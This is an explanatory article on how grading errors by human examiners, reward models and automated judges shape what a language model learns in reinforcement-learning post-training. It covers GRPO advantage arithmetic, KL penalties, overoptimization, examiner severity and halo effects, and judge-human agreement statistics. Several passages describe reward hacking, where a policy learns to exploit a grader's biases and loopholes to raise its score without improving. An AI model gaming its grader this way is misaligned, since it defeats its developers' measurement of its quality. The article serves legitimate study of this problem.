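# How fallible graders shape what a trained model learns to say

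## How a grade becomes a change in what a model says

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random according to a set of probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, a person or another program grades them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scores derive from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its usual stages, from instruction tuning, through training a model that gives the scores, to several ways of optimizing the language model against those scores.

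The *grader* is the person or system that scores an answer. The model in training is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Graders make mistakes, and the training algorithm acts on mistaken scores as well as sound ones because it cannot distinguish them. Some errors may cancel out over thousands of answers, while others may add up to a lasting change in what the model says.

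### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a maths problem. The policy answers it eight times, and the answers differ because they are sampled at random. A grader marks each answer 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected), and the algorithm compares each mark with the group's average. It then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its probabilities, so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, stress that the method depends on differences between the marks within a group. If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every mark equals the average, so the marks give the algorithm no basis for making any answer more or less probable.

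In this loop, the policy learns only from its own answers and the marks they receive, not from correct solutions supplied to it. A grader can therefore reward only behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. The loop also uses many marks. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model for 300 steps per run, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Each run therefore had 76,800 graded answers, far more than most teams could pay people to read.

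### Who or what does the grading

An *examiner* is a human grader and a *judge* an automated one. Graders differ mainly in what they have to go on.

| Grader | What it works from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | The prompt and one or more answers | A score, or a choice between two answers |
| Reward model | The prompt and an answer, after earlier training on human or machine preferences | A single number |
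| Reference-free judge | The prompt, an answer and written instructions, but no correct answer | A verdict or score, often with reasons |
| Judge shown a reference | The same, plus a correct answer | A verdict on whether the two agree |
| Rubric checker | The prompt, an answer and a list of weighted criteria | A verdict on each criterion, which a formula turns into one score |
| Answer key | A stored correct answer and a rule for matching | Match or no match |

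Where an answer key exists, developers have good reason to use it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) retraces that decision and quotes the team's reason for leaving out a neural reward model: at large scale it "may suffer from reward hacking". In reward hacking, the model being trained learns to raise its score without getting better at the task.

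An answer key needs a correct answer that a program can match, and most work that people want from a model has no such answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, puts the vast majority of real-world tasks in this group. For example, a program can't tell whether advice to a patient is sound or a summary is fair by comparing it with a stored answer. Even when a reference answer exists, the matching rule can miss a correct answer written in a different form. Developers therefore often use a language model as a judge to compare the policy's answer with the reference, as Lyu and colleagues describe.

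People could grade the open-ended tasks, as they did when RLHF began, but this takes a great deal of human labelling. Judges are cheaper. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used judges with rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions, where quality depends on several criteria at once. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the checker.

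DeepSeek's more recent practice combines the two approaches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases to grade tasks that are easy to verify and a rubric-guided judge for the rest, with no conventional reward model. The policy network is also the judge, and training improves its judging along with its answers. This reduces the need for human labels, but a grader that shares its parameters with the policy seems likely to share some of its misconceptions.

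### What it means for a grader to be wrong

Training raises a score called the *proxy reward*, which stands in for *true quality*, the quality the grader should measure. The two can differ even when the grader has an answer key. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that graders for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that tests for code are always incomplete.

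When a grader can only accept or reject answers, a *false positive* is a wrong answer that it accepts and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A grader can have high overall accuracy even when one of these rates is high. For example, if 90 of 100 answers are right and the grader accepts all 100, it is 90% accurate but has a false-positive rate of 100%.

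For scores on a scale, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias depends on features of the answer that earn undeserved credit, such as self-praise or a particular choice of words. Noise is the remaining error in the evaluation. *Reward hacking* means that the proxy reward rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls, so the increase in the sum comes from the bias.

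Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any proxy meets this condition, because across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, it can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same value. The theorem shows only that raising the proxy can lower the true reward, and a given training run may stop well before that happens.

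To detect hacking, researchers need a measure of true quality that isn't used in training. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based checker, which agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. For open-ended tasks, researchers usually substitute another judge, which also makes errors.

### The arithmetic of a group of eight

The training step above is an example of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of the group instead, which saves memory and computing. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

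advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The sign says whether the answer becomes more or less likely, and the size says how hard the update pushes.

Suppose the grader accepts one answer out of eight. The mean grade is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the grader accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.463, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.463, or about 0.54.

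| Answers accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. Bay and Yearick divide by eight, which gives 2.65 and 0.58 and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.)

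If all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong, a sound grader rejects them all, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the grader mistakenly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.47, and the model learns only to write more answers like it. On an easy prompt, a wrong answer accepted alongside five right ones gets +0.54, as does each of the right ones. A mistaken acceptance therefore weighs about 4.6 times as much on the hard prompt. Mistaken rejections weigh most on easy prompts, where a good answer gets −2.47 if it is the only one of eight rejected.

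Early in Lyu and colleagues' training runs, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard prompt carried about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy prompt.

This imbalance applies to single answers. A group as a whole moves the model furthest when it splits evenly. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)), where k is the number of accepted answers and G is the size of the group. Other things equal, a four–four split moves the model about one and a half times as far as a one–seven split, and a unanimous group doesn't move it at all. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. In some of those groups every answer is wrong, so if the grader accepted one by mistake, there would be no correct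 answer to share the reward. A grader that gives every answer the same score also has no effect, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the answers were wrong.

Part of the imbalance comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this effect a difficulty bias, and the Dr. GRPO variant drops the division. The lone accepted answer then gets 0.875 and each of the six gets 0.25, which is still a ratio of 3.5. Dropping the division therefore reduces the effect of a false positive on hard prompts but does not remove it.

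### Holding the policy near its starting point

Many training recipes subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over answers that the current policy gives, of the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference. Training then maximizes

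expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so the policy should stay near them, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy under this objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the total is one. If the grader overrates one answer by a full point, the odds of that answer against any correctly rated one grow by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The penalty limits how far a grading error can shift the policy, but it also limits justified shifts in the same way.

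Several recent recipes leave it out. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes it to allow more exploration, and Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists a setting of zero for GSPO, a GRPO variant. Lyu and colleagues also trained without it. Without it, training can move the policy more freely toward whatever the grader scores highly.

### Training on pairs and picking the best of several

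Human raters often find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. Standard RLHF trains a reward model on these comparisons and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two answers' rewards. If the gap is one point, raters should prefer the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and takes a larger step when the policy's implied ranking disagrees with the label. If that ranking is correct and the label is wrong, DPO therefore takes a larger step toward favouring the worse answer.

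In *best-of-N selection*, the policy writes N answers, a grader scores them, and only the top one goes to the user or into a set of examples for further training. The selection itself doesn't change the model's parameters. A larger N makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also that they include one the grader overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this pressure grows. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. In their setup, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It did not improve the large model's score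 at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warned that this result could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same form of curve fits DPO and related methods, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

A policy can safely move further when its grader has learned from more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They confirmed the pattern with a large reward model as the source of truth, as Gao and colleagues had done, so both studies show how a small reward model falls short of a larger one, but neither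 shows how far the larger one departs from people's judgments. Because the benefit of extra data is logarithmic, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only roughly doubles the KL divergence worth allowing and raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

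## Severity, halo and surface impressions in human examining

Reward models learn from human preferences, and many tests of automated judges use human verdicts as the standard. People also make grading errors, which researchers in education and personnel selection have measured for more than a century.

### Different marks for the same script

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had high school English teachers grade copies of the same two papers. According to the education researcher Thomas Guskey, quoted in *The world has changed since 1912, but have our grading practices?* (2013), 147 teachers took part, and their percentage grades for the first paper ranged from 64 to 98. Starch and Elliott repeated the study with mathematics, where they expected closer agreement, but Meadows and Billington report in their review of research on marking that the mathematics marks varied even more.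 Starch and Elliott suggested that some teachers took the poor appearance of the script into account while others ignored it.

Brimi's *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* repeated the English study in a single school district, with teachers who had just been trained in a common scheme for judging writing. The 73 teachers who used a 100-point scale gave the same paper scores from 50 to 96, which shows that a shared scheme can leave a great deal of disagreement in place. The result doesn't show that training increased disagreement, because some of the teachers hadn't assigned points to each trait as instructed, and a range depends on the two most extreme graders.

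*What we know about grading* summarizes an early study of why teachers' marks vary. Differences between schools' standards had no influence, and differences between individual teachers' standards had some, but two other causes mattered more. Teachers gave different weight to elements such as content and form, and they could not reliably tell apart papers of nearly equal merit. In 1915 Starch reduced the average variability between teachers from 4.2 points to 2.8 by making them use five categories with a fixed distribution. A fixed distribution stops one teacher from marking everybody lower than another does, but teachers can still disagree about what makes a paper good.

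For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers from several occupations, including teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 student essays into nine grades. About 94% of the essays received at least seven different grades. More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the idiosyncratic preferences of individual readers. Part of the rest came from tastes that groups of readers shared, with some groups attending mostly to ideas and others to organization or mechanics.

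An earlier study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), found more agreement when it analyzed the correlations between 20 readers of 38 essays. One large common factor indicated considerable agreement, and three weak ones may have reflected separate schools of thought, though they could also have been chance groupings. But a correlation does not measure how high or low a reader marks overall. If one reader gives every essay 20 points less than another does, their marks still correlate perfectly. Readers can therefore largely agree on which essays are better and still give the same essay very different grades.

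### Hawks and doves

*Severity* is a grader's general tendency to mark low or high, whatever the answer. Medical examiners call their strict colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured severity in the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks. Each candidate completed seven tasks, and two examiners watched each task and marked it independently from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass). The pass mark was 41 out of 56. Because both examiners saw the same encounter, a consistent gap between their marks must have come from the examiners.

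Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variance, the part of the spread in marks that the statistical model could explain. Examiner severity accounted for 12% and task difficulty for 1%. Severity was roughly normally distributed, with most examiners near the middle, so hawks and doves are the two ends of a continuum. Adjusting for severity would have passed 263 candidates who failed and failed 156 who passed, together about 4% of all candidates. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* (2013) points out that the effect on results was small partly because each candidate met ten examiners, which reduced each one's influence.

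Other studies put the examiner's share much higher. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) cites a share as high as 45%. It reviews research on examinations in which medical students pass through short stations, each with its own task and marking scheme. The 45% appears to come from a 2008 study of communication skills by Harasym and colleagues. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (Faherty, Counihan and colleagues, 2020) gives that study's figures as 44% for examiner severity and only 10.3% for student ability. Removing the effect of severity in that six-station examination moved 11% of candidates across the pass mark. *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors* (Finn, Cantillon and Flaherty, 2014) lists a figure of 29% from a workplace assessment.

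These percentages are hard to compare because each is a share of a different total. The examiners' share rises when the candidates are more alike, even if the examiners behave as before. In McManus and colleagues' data, halving the spread of candidate ability would raise the examiners' share from 12% to about 35%. The number of examiners per candidate determines how much of this variation reaches the final result. A figure of 45% therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of every candidate's mark depends on the examiner.

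Examiners can differ in severity even when they use detailed checklists. Schleicher, Leitner and colleagues (2017), in *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam*, introduced the same knee and shoulder examinations at five German medical schools. One reference examiner travelled to all of them and scored each student alongside a local examiner. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement ranged from only 0.158 to 0.387. Local examiners gave higher average marks for knowledge and technique at every school where the comparison was possible, and at some schools the averages differed by 10% to 15% for the same performances.

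### Halo

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named a different error, halo, in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. The officers scored each man separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports the correlations from one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. Intelligence correlated with physique at 0.51, with leadership at 0.58 and with character at 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across eight officers, ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with ratings of flying ability, a highly specialized skill.

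Thorndike thought that these correlations were too high and too even. Intelligence and physique have little to do with each other, and random errors in ratings normally lower correlations, so a correlation of 0.51 between them from one officer's impressions was implausible. The figures were also strikingly close together, although traits as different as physique, leadership and character should relate to intelligence to very different degrees. Thorndike concluded that a general opinion of the man had influenced every separate rating. This is the *halo effect*, which also occurs when one salient trait raises or lowers the scores for the rest.

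High correlations between ratings don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities sometimes do go together. In *Variability and dimensionality of students' and supervisors' mini-CEX scores*, supervisors rated medical students on six aspects of their work with patients. The ratings, even for aspects as different as counselling and organization, were so closely correlated that a single factor described them. This could be a halo effect, or the better students may have been better at everything. The definition of halo has also been disputed. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that researchers disagreed about how to define several standard rating errors, and disagreed even more about which statistics measured them.

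*Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* reports that one assessor's scores in different domains correlated at between 0.73 and 0.94, while another's correlated at between −0.14 and 0.48. Some of this difference would arise by chance, but real links between the candidates' skills should not depend so heavily on who is marking, so there is reason to suspect that the correlations come partly from the assessors.

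Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, tested for a halo effect by training medical students to act out either an excellent or a borderline performance, with social competence scripted to be the same in both. Twenty examiners then marked recordings of a station on a bowel disease. They gave the excellent performers an average of 4.80 out of 5 for social competence and the borderline performers 4.13. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in manner, because the scripts told some performers to answer hesitantly or only when prompted. The result is still stronger evidence of a halo than a high correlation would be, because social competence was meant to be constant.

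Essay marking shows the same pattern. Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013) had university teachers watch a student give either a good or a poor talk and then mark unrelated written work by that student. The teachers gave identical written work higher marks after the good talk, so the difference had to come from their earlier impression.

### Order, contrast and appearance

A mark can also depend on when the examiner gives it. Chong and colleagues cite a study in which the first and last students of the day at a station differed by an average of 3.27% of the marks. The study predicted that two students who failed would have passed in the morning. The evidence is mixed on whether marks fall or rise over time, since other work suggests that tired examiners miss errors and give higher marks later on.

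Contrast effects are more consistent. Examiners who have just seen several good performances give a borderline candidate lower marks than examiners who have just seen poor ones. Chong and colleagues report that this happens in clinical and non-clinical examinations in several countries, and that examiners are largely unaware of it. Their explanation is that examiners build a standard from the performances they remember, especially early ones, instead of applying the fixed standard in their instructions.

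Appearance and length are features of the work itself, but the mathematics teachers who took account of an untidy script were marking something unrelated to the mathematics. Length is harder to classify, because a writer with more to say usually writes more. The SAT, the American college admissions test, added an essay in 2005. Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared length with score in sample SAT essays that human readers had graded from 1 to 6. The shortest, at about 100 words, received a 1, and the longest, at about 400 words, received a 6. Perelman told *The New York Times* that year that grading the samples by length alone would give the right score more than 90% of the time.

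The College Board, which owns the SAT, chose those samples to illustrate each score, so they probably exaggerate the link. Its researchers later found a weaker but substantial correlation in a larger set of real essays. Neither result shows how much of the credit for length was undeserved. Measuring that would require an experiment that adds words to an essay without adding content.

### What statistical adjustment can remove

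McManus and colleagues estimated severity with a many-facet Rasch model. This model treats the odds of a higher mark as the result of several separate influences, or facets:

log-odds of the higher mark = candidate's ability − task difficulty − height of the mark − examiner's severity

Suppose a candidate has an even chance of getting a pass rather than a fail from an average examiner. Given the spread in examiners' strictness that McManus and colleagues found, that chance falls to 42% with an examiner one standard deviation stricter than average, and to 34% with one who is two standard deviations stricter.

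The model estimates each examiner's severity by comparing the marks different examiners give the same performance. If examiner A works with B, and B later works with C, the two comparisons also place A relative to C. Every examiner must be connected to the others through such a chain. Three sittings of the examination were enough to connect all the examiners, but in one pair of sittings they formed 19 groups with no links between them. The estimates also need many observations. The standard error of an examiner's severity was about 0.19 after 50 candidates, more than half the standard deviation between examiners, and 0.07 after 400.

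Adjustment also works better if examiners keep their usual severity. For examiners with at least 200 candidates, severity in the earlier sittings correlated at 0.60 with severity in the later ones. McManus and colleagues therefore advise against telling hawks to soften. A fixed bias can be subtracted, but it is harder to correct the marks of an examiner who compensates unevenly.

Severity can also vary from task to task. Finn and colleagues had 12 examiners mark recordings of the same six students at five stations, each marked out of 40. One examiner was severe throughout, with median marks between 13 and 16.1 at every station. Another gave the highest median for basic life support, 37.9, but a median of only 18 for explaining a prescription, where the most generous examiner's median was 28. A single severity value describes the first examiner well but not the second, whose marks show what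 statisticians call an *interaction*, an effect that depends on the combination of examiner and task.

| Kind of error | Example | What a Rasch adjustment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | An examiner gives the same performance a 2 one day and a 3 the next | Estimate its size, but not correct the individual mark |
| Constant severity | A hawk marks everybody low | Remove it, if enough shared marks connect the examiners |
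| A feature that some examiners reward | Only some teachers mark an untidy script down | Remove it only if the model includes that interaction and the data can support it |
| A feature that nearly all examiners reward | Longer essays get more credit than their content deserves | Nothing, without a separate measure of quality |

Random inconsistency remains substantial even in a large, well-run examination. McManus and colleagues calculated that a candidate with 41 marks had a 95% chance of a true score between 35 and 47. They warn that their model leaves out interactions between examiners and candidates or tasks, so its reliability estimates are probably too high. Taking more marks from more examiners narrows the range, because independent errors partly cancel out.

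The last row of the table is the most troublesome. If every examiner gives extra credit to long answers, the model's ability estimates will be higher for candidates who write them. Comparing examiners can't expose the error because the examiners agree. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla, 2026) makes the general point that measures of consistency between raters cannot by themselves show that ratings are accurate. An analyst could add length to the model as another facet, but would still have to decide how much of its effect was deserved.

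### Candidates who write for the grader

Candidates can prepare for a preference that most graders share, but they can do little with random inconsistency or the severity of an examiner they haven't met. Perelman tried this by coaching 16 students who had done poorly on the SAT essay and planned to retake it. As Perelman described it to *The New York Times Magazine* in 2014, the advice was to include plenty of detail without worrying whether it was true, to use impressive words such as "plethora" and "myriad", and to add memorized quotations whether or not they were relevant. Fifteen of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile on the essay.

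Human readers marked these essays. An improvement that large in 15 of 16 students is hard to explain by luck alone, although the group was small, there was no comparison group, and students who retake a test after a bad result tend to improve anyway. The students were also exploiting a deliberate policy, since the College Board told its readers to score the writing and not the correctness of the facts. This policy made marking quicker and more uniform, but it meant that an invented example could score as high as a real one.

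Cruder methods can fool scoring programs. For a study published in 2001, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, invited writing experts to try to fool its essay-scoring program, e-rater. One of them wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and received the top score. In 2014 Perelman and a group of students from MIT and Harvard built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. MY Access!, a commercial scoring product, gave 5.4 out of 6 to a BABEL essay on privacy produced for a reporter from *The Chronicle of Higher Education*.

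In response to Perelman's criticisms, ETS researchers said in 2012 that e-rater was never meant to check facts, and ETS pairs the program with human readers in high-stakes tests. ETS officials also argued that Perelman's advice was too complex for most students to absorb, and that any student who could apply it was showing the kind of thinking the test should reward. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) of ETS later developed a detector so that e-rater could flag BABEL essays.

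The human reader is probably the strongest of these safeguards, because a person notices at once that an essay is meaningless or repeats itself 37 times. A reader is much less likely to notice an invented quotation in a fluent essay. The BABEL detector recognizes essays from one generator, and the scoring program may still give high marks to empty writing from another source. The College Board went further in its 2016 redesign of the SAT, making the essay optional and asking students to analyse a supplied passage, which made memorized examples less useful.

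### From a few examinations to thousands of grades

A candidate in the physicians' examination receives 14 marks at a sitting, while the small model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments received 76,800 in a single run. Training can therefore act on preferences far too slight for a candidate to notice. Suppose a grader accepts padded answers 52% of the time and equally good plain ones 50% of the time. Nobody could detect that gap from 14 marks. With 76,800 marks split evenly between the two kinds of answer, the gap would be about five and a half times its standard error. The training algorithm doesn't run this test, but a small push in the same direction at each step can have a similar effect.

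A policy also usually faces the same grader throughout training. A medical candidate has no reason to prepare for one examiner's dislike of a certain phrase, because the next examiner may not share it. But when a single judge grades every answer, the policy can learn from that dislike just as it would from one shared by all graders. The individual readers' preferences that Diederich and colleagues treated as idiosyncratic could therefore matter more to a policy than to a candidate.

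ETS's argument about complex advice doesn't apply to models either. The argument depends on candidates needing some skill to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. A model doesn't need that skill, because training reinforces whatever scored well, even an irrelevant quotation that appeared by chance.

Candidates have one advantage over a policy, since someone can tell them what works. Perelman's students learned their methods from a teacher, whereas a policy must first produce an exploit by chance. Candidates may also care about honesty or learning the subject, which can keep them from using an easy trick. For these reasons, the test-preparation industry is a closer human counterpart to a policy than any single candidate is. It collects results from many candidates over many years and teaches the next group whatever scored well. Examination boards can respond between sittings by changing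 the questions or the marking instructions, while many training runs keep the same grader throughout.

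## How closely automated judges agree with people, and what agreement fails to predict

Before training a policy against a judge, developers usually test the judge on a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. If the verdicts match closely enough, developers use the judge to grade answers at scale. They can measure agreement in several ways, and the same judge can look very different depending on the measure.

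### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers that two graders mark alike. Some of it arises by chance, because two graders who each accept nearly everything will usually coincide. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

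Suppose a person and a judge grade the same 100 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 89 | 5 |
| Person rejects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose an automated judge and a person grade the same 100 answers, each accepts 94, and they agree on 90. At those acceptance rates, they would agree 88.72% of the time by chance (0.94² + 0.06²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. If each had accepted 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

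For a judge that will supply rewards, this drop in kappa is a useful warning. The person rejected six answers, and the judge accepted five of them. If the person was right, the judge has a false-positive rate of 83%, even though it agrees with the person 90% of the time. Some researchers instead treat the drop as a fault in kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, citing a 1990 paper by Cicchetti and Feinstein on the paradox of high agreement with low kappa. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) argues that when nearly all ratings fall in one category, kappa measures how rare disagreement is, not how serious.

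Neither measure shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of a model's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. A judge that was too lenient could reach the same overall agreement, and training against it would reward many more wrong answers.

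*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it because it works with any number of graders. On an ordered scale, it can also count a small difference between grades as a small disagreement. For *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded a chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on only 56% of the answers, but alpha was 0.69 because many of the splits were between 1 and 2. A version of kappa for several graders was lower because it treats any difference as a complete disagreement.

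Percent agreement also depends on how fine the scale is. In *Validating an assessment and feedback instrument for use in dietetics education* (Moe, Dahl and colleagues, 2025), 65 dietitians watched three filmed consultations and scored each student's skills from 1 to 9. Depending on the skill and the film, between 14% and 42% of them gave exactly the score an expert panel had chosen. Reducing the scale to three bands raised agreement to between 63% and 98%.

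### How well judges match people

The early case for automated judges relied largely on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' 2023 set of conversational test questions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes their result as over 80% agreement between strong judges and human preferences. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and this finding was the justification for using judges at scale.

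Several studies report equally good results on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with six annotators 86.7% of the time on whether responses showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour, with a kappa of 0.71, close to the figure for pairs of annotators. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on three aspects of answers and found kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

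Agreement can vary a good deal within one study. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested three judges on agents that operate software through its screens, and their kappas with human labels were 0.82 to 0.87. The judges rarely disagreed with people about whether an agent had completed its task, but disagreed more often about whether it had seen the evidence for its claims, especially when the evidence was an image or a layout. Agreement varied more in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

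On some tasks, automated judges agree poorly with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that automatic grades for a Polish legal qualifying exam diverged substantially from those of human assessors. *LLMs Instead of Human Judges?* tested 11 models on 20 datasets of human annotations, and each model's correlation with people varied widely across datasets. Agreement with people on chat questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge will agree with them on legal or medical answers.

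This variation depends partly on whether the answer can be checked. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues had five automated judges and three people grade the same 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the correlations between pairs of graders.

| What they graded | Judge with person | Person with person |
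|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer contained invented content | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The judges came close to the human level of agreement only on the checkable requirements. That level is low for the other two, so even a judge that matched it would often disagree with any one person.

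Correlation also doesn't measure how severe a judge is, as with essay readers. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 below. On four sets of English essays, two trained people's average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

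Most of the judges were consistent when they marked the same essay repeatedly, so averaging several marks from one judge would make the score steadier but not more accurate. Updating a judge can also change how harshly it marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results of an agreement test on one version may not hold for the next.

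### Questions the judge cannot answer

Many of these tests mix questions that the judge could answer itself with questions that it could not. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, separated the two. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with correct answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered them all, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test the judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts depended on what else it saw:

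| Reference answer shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

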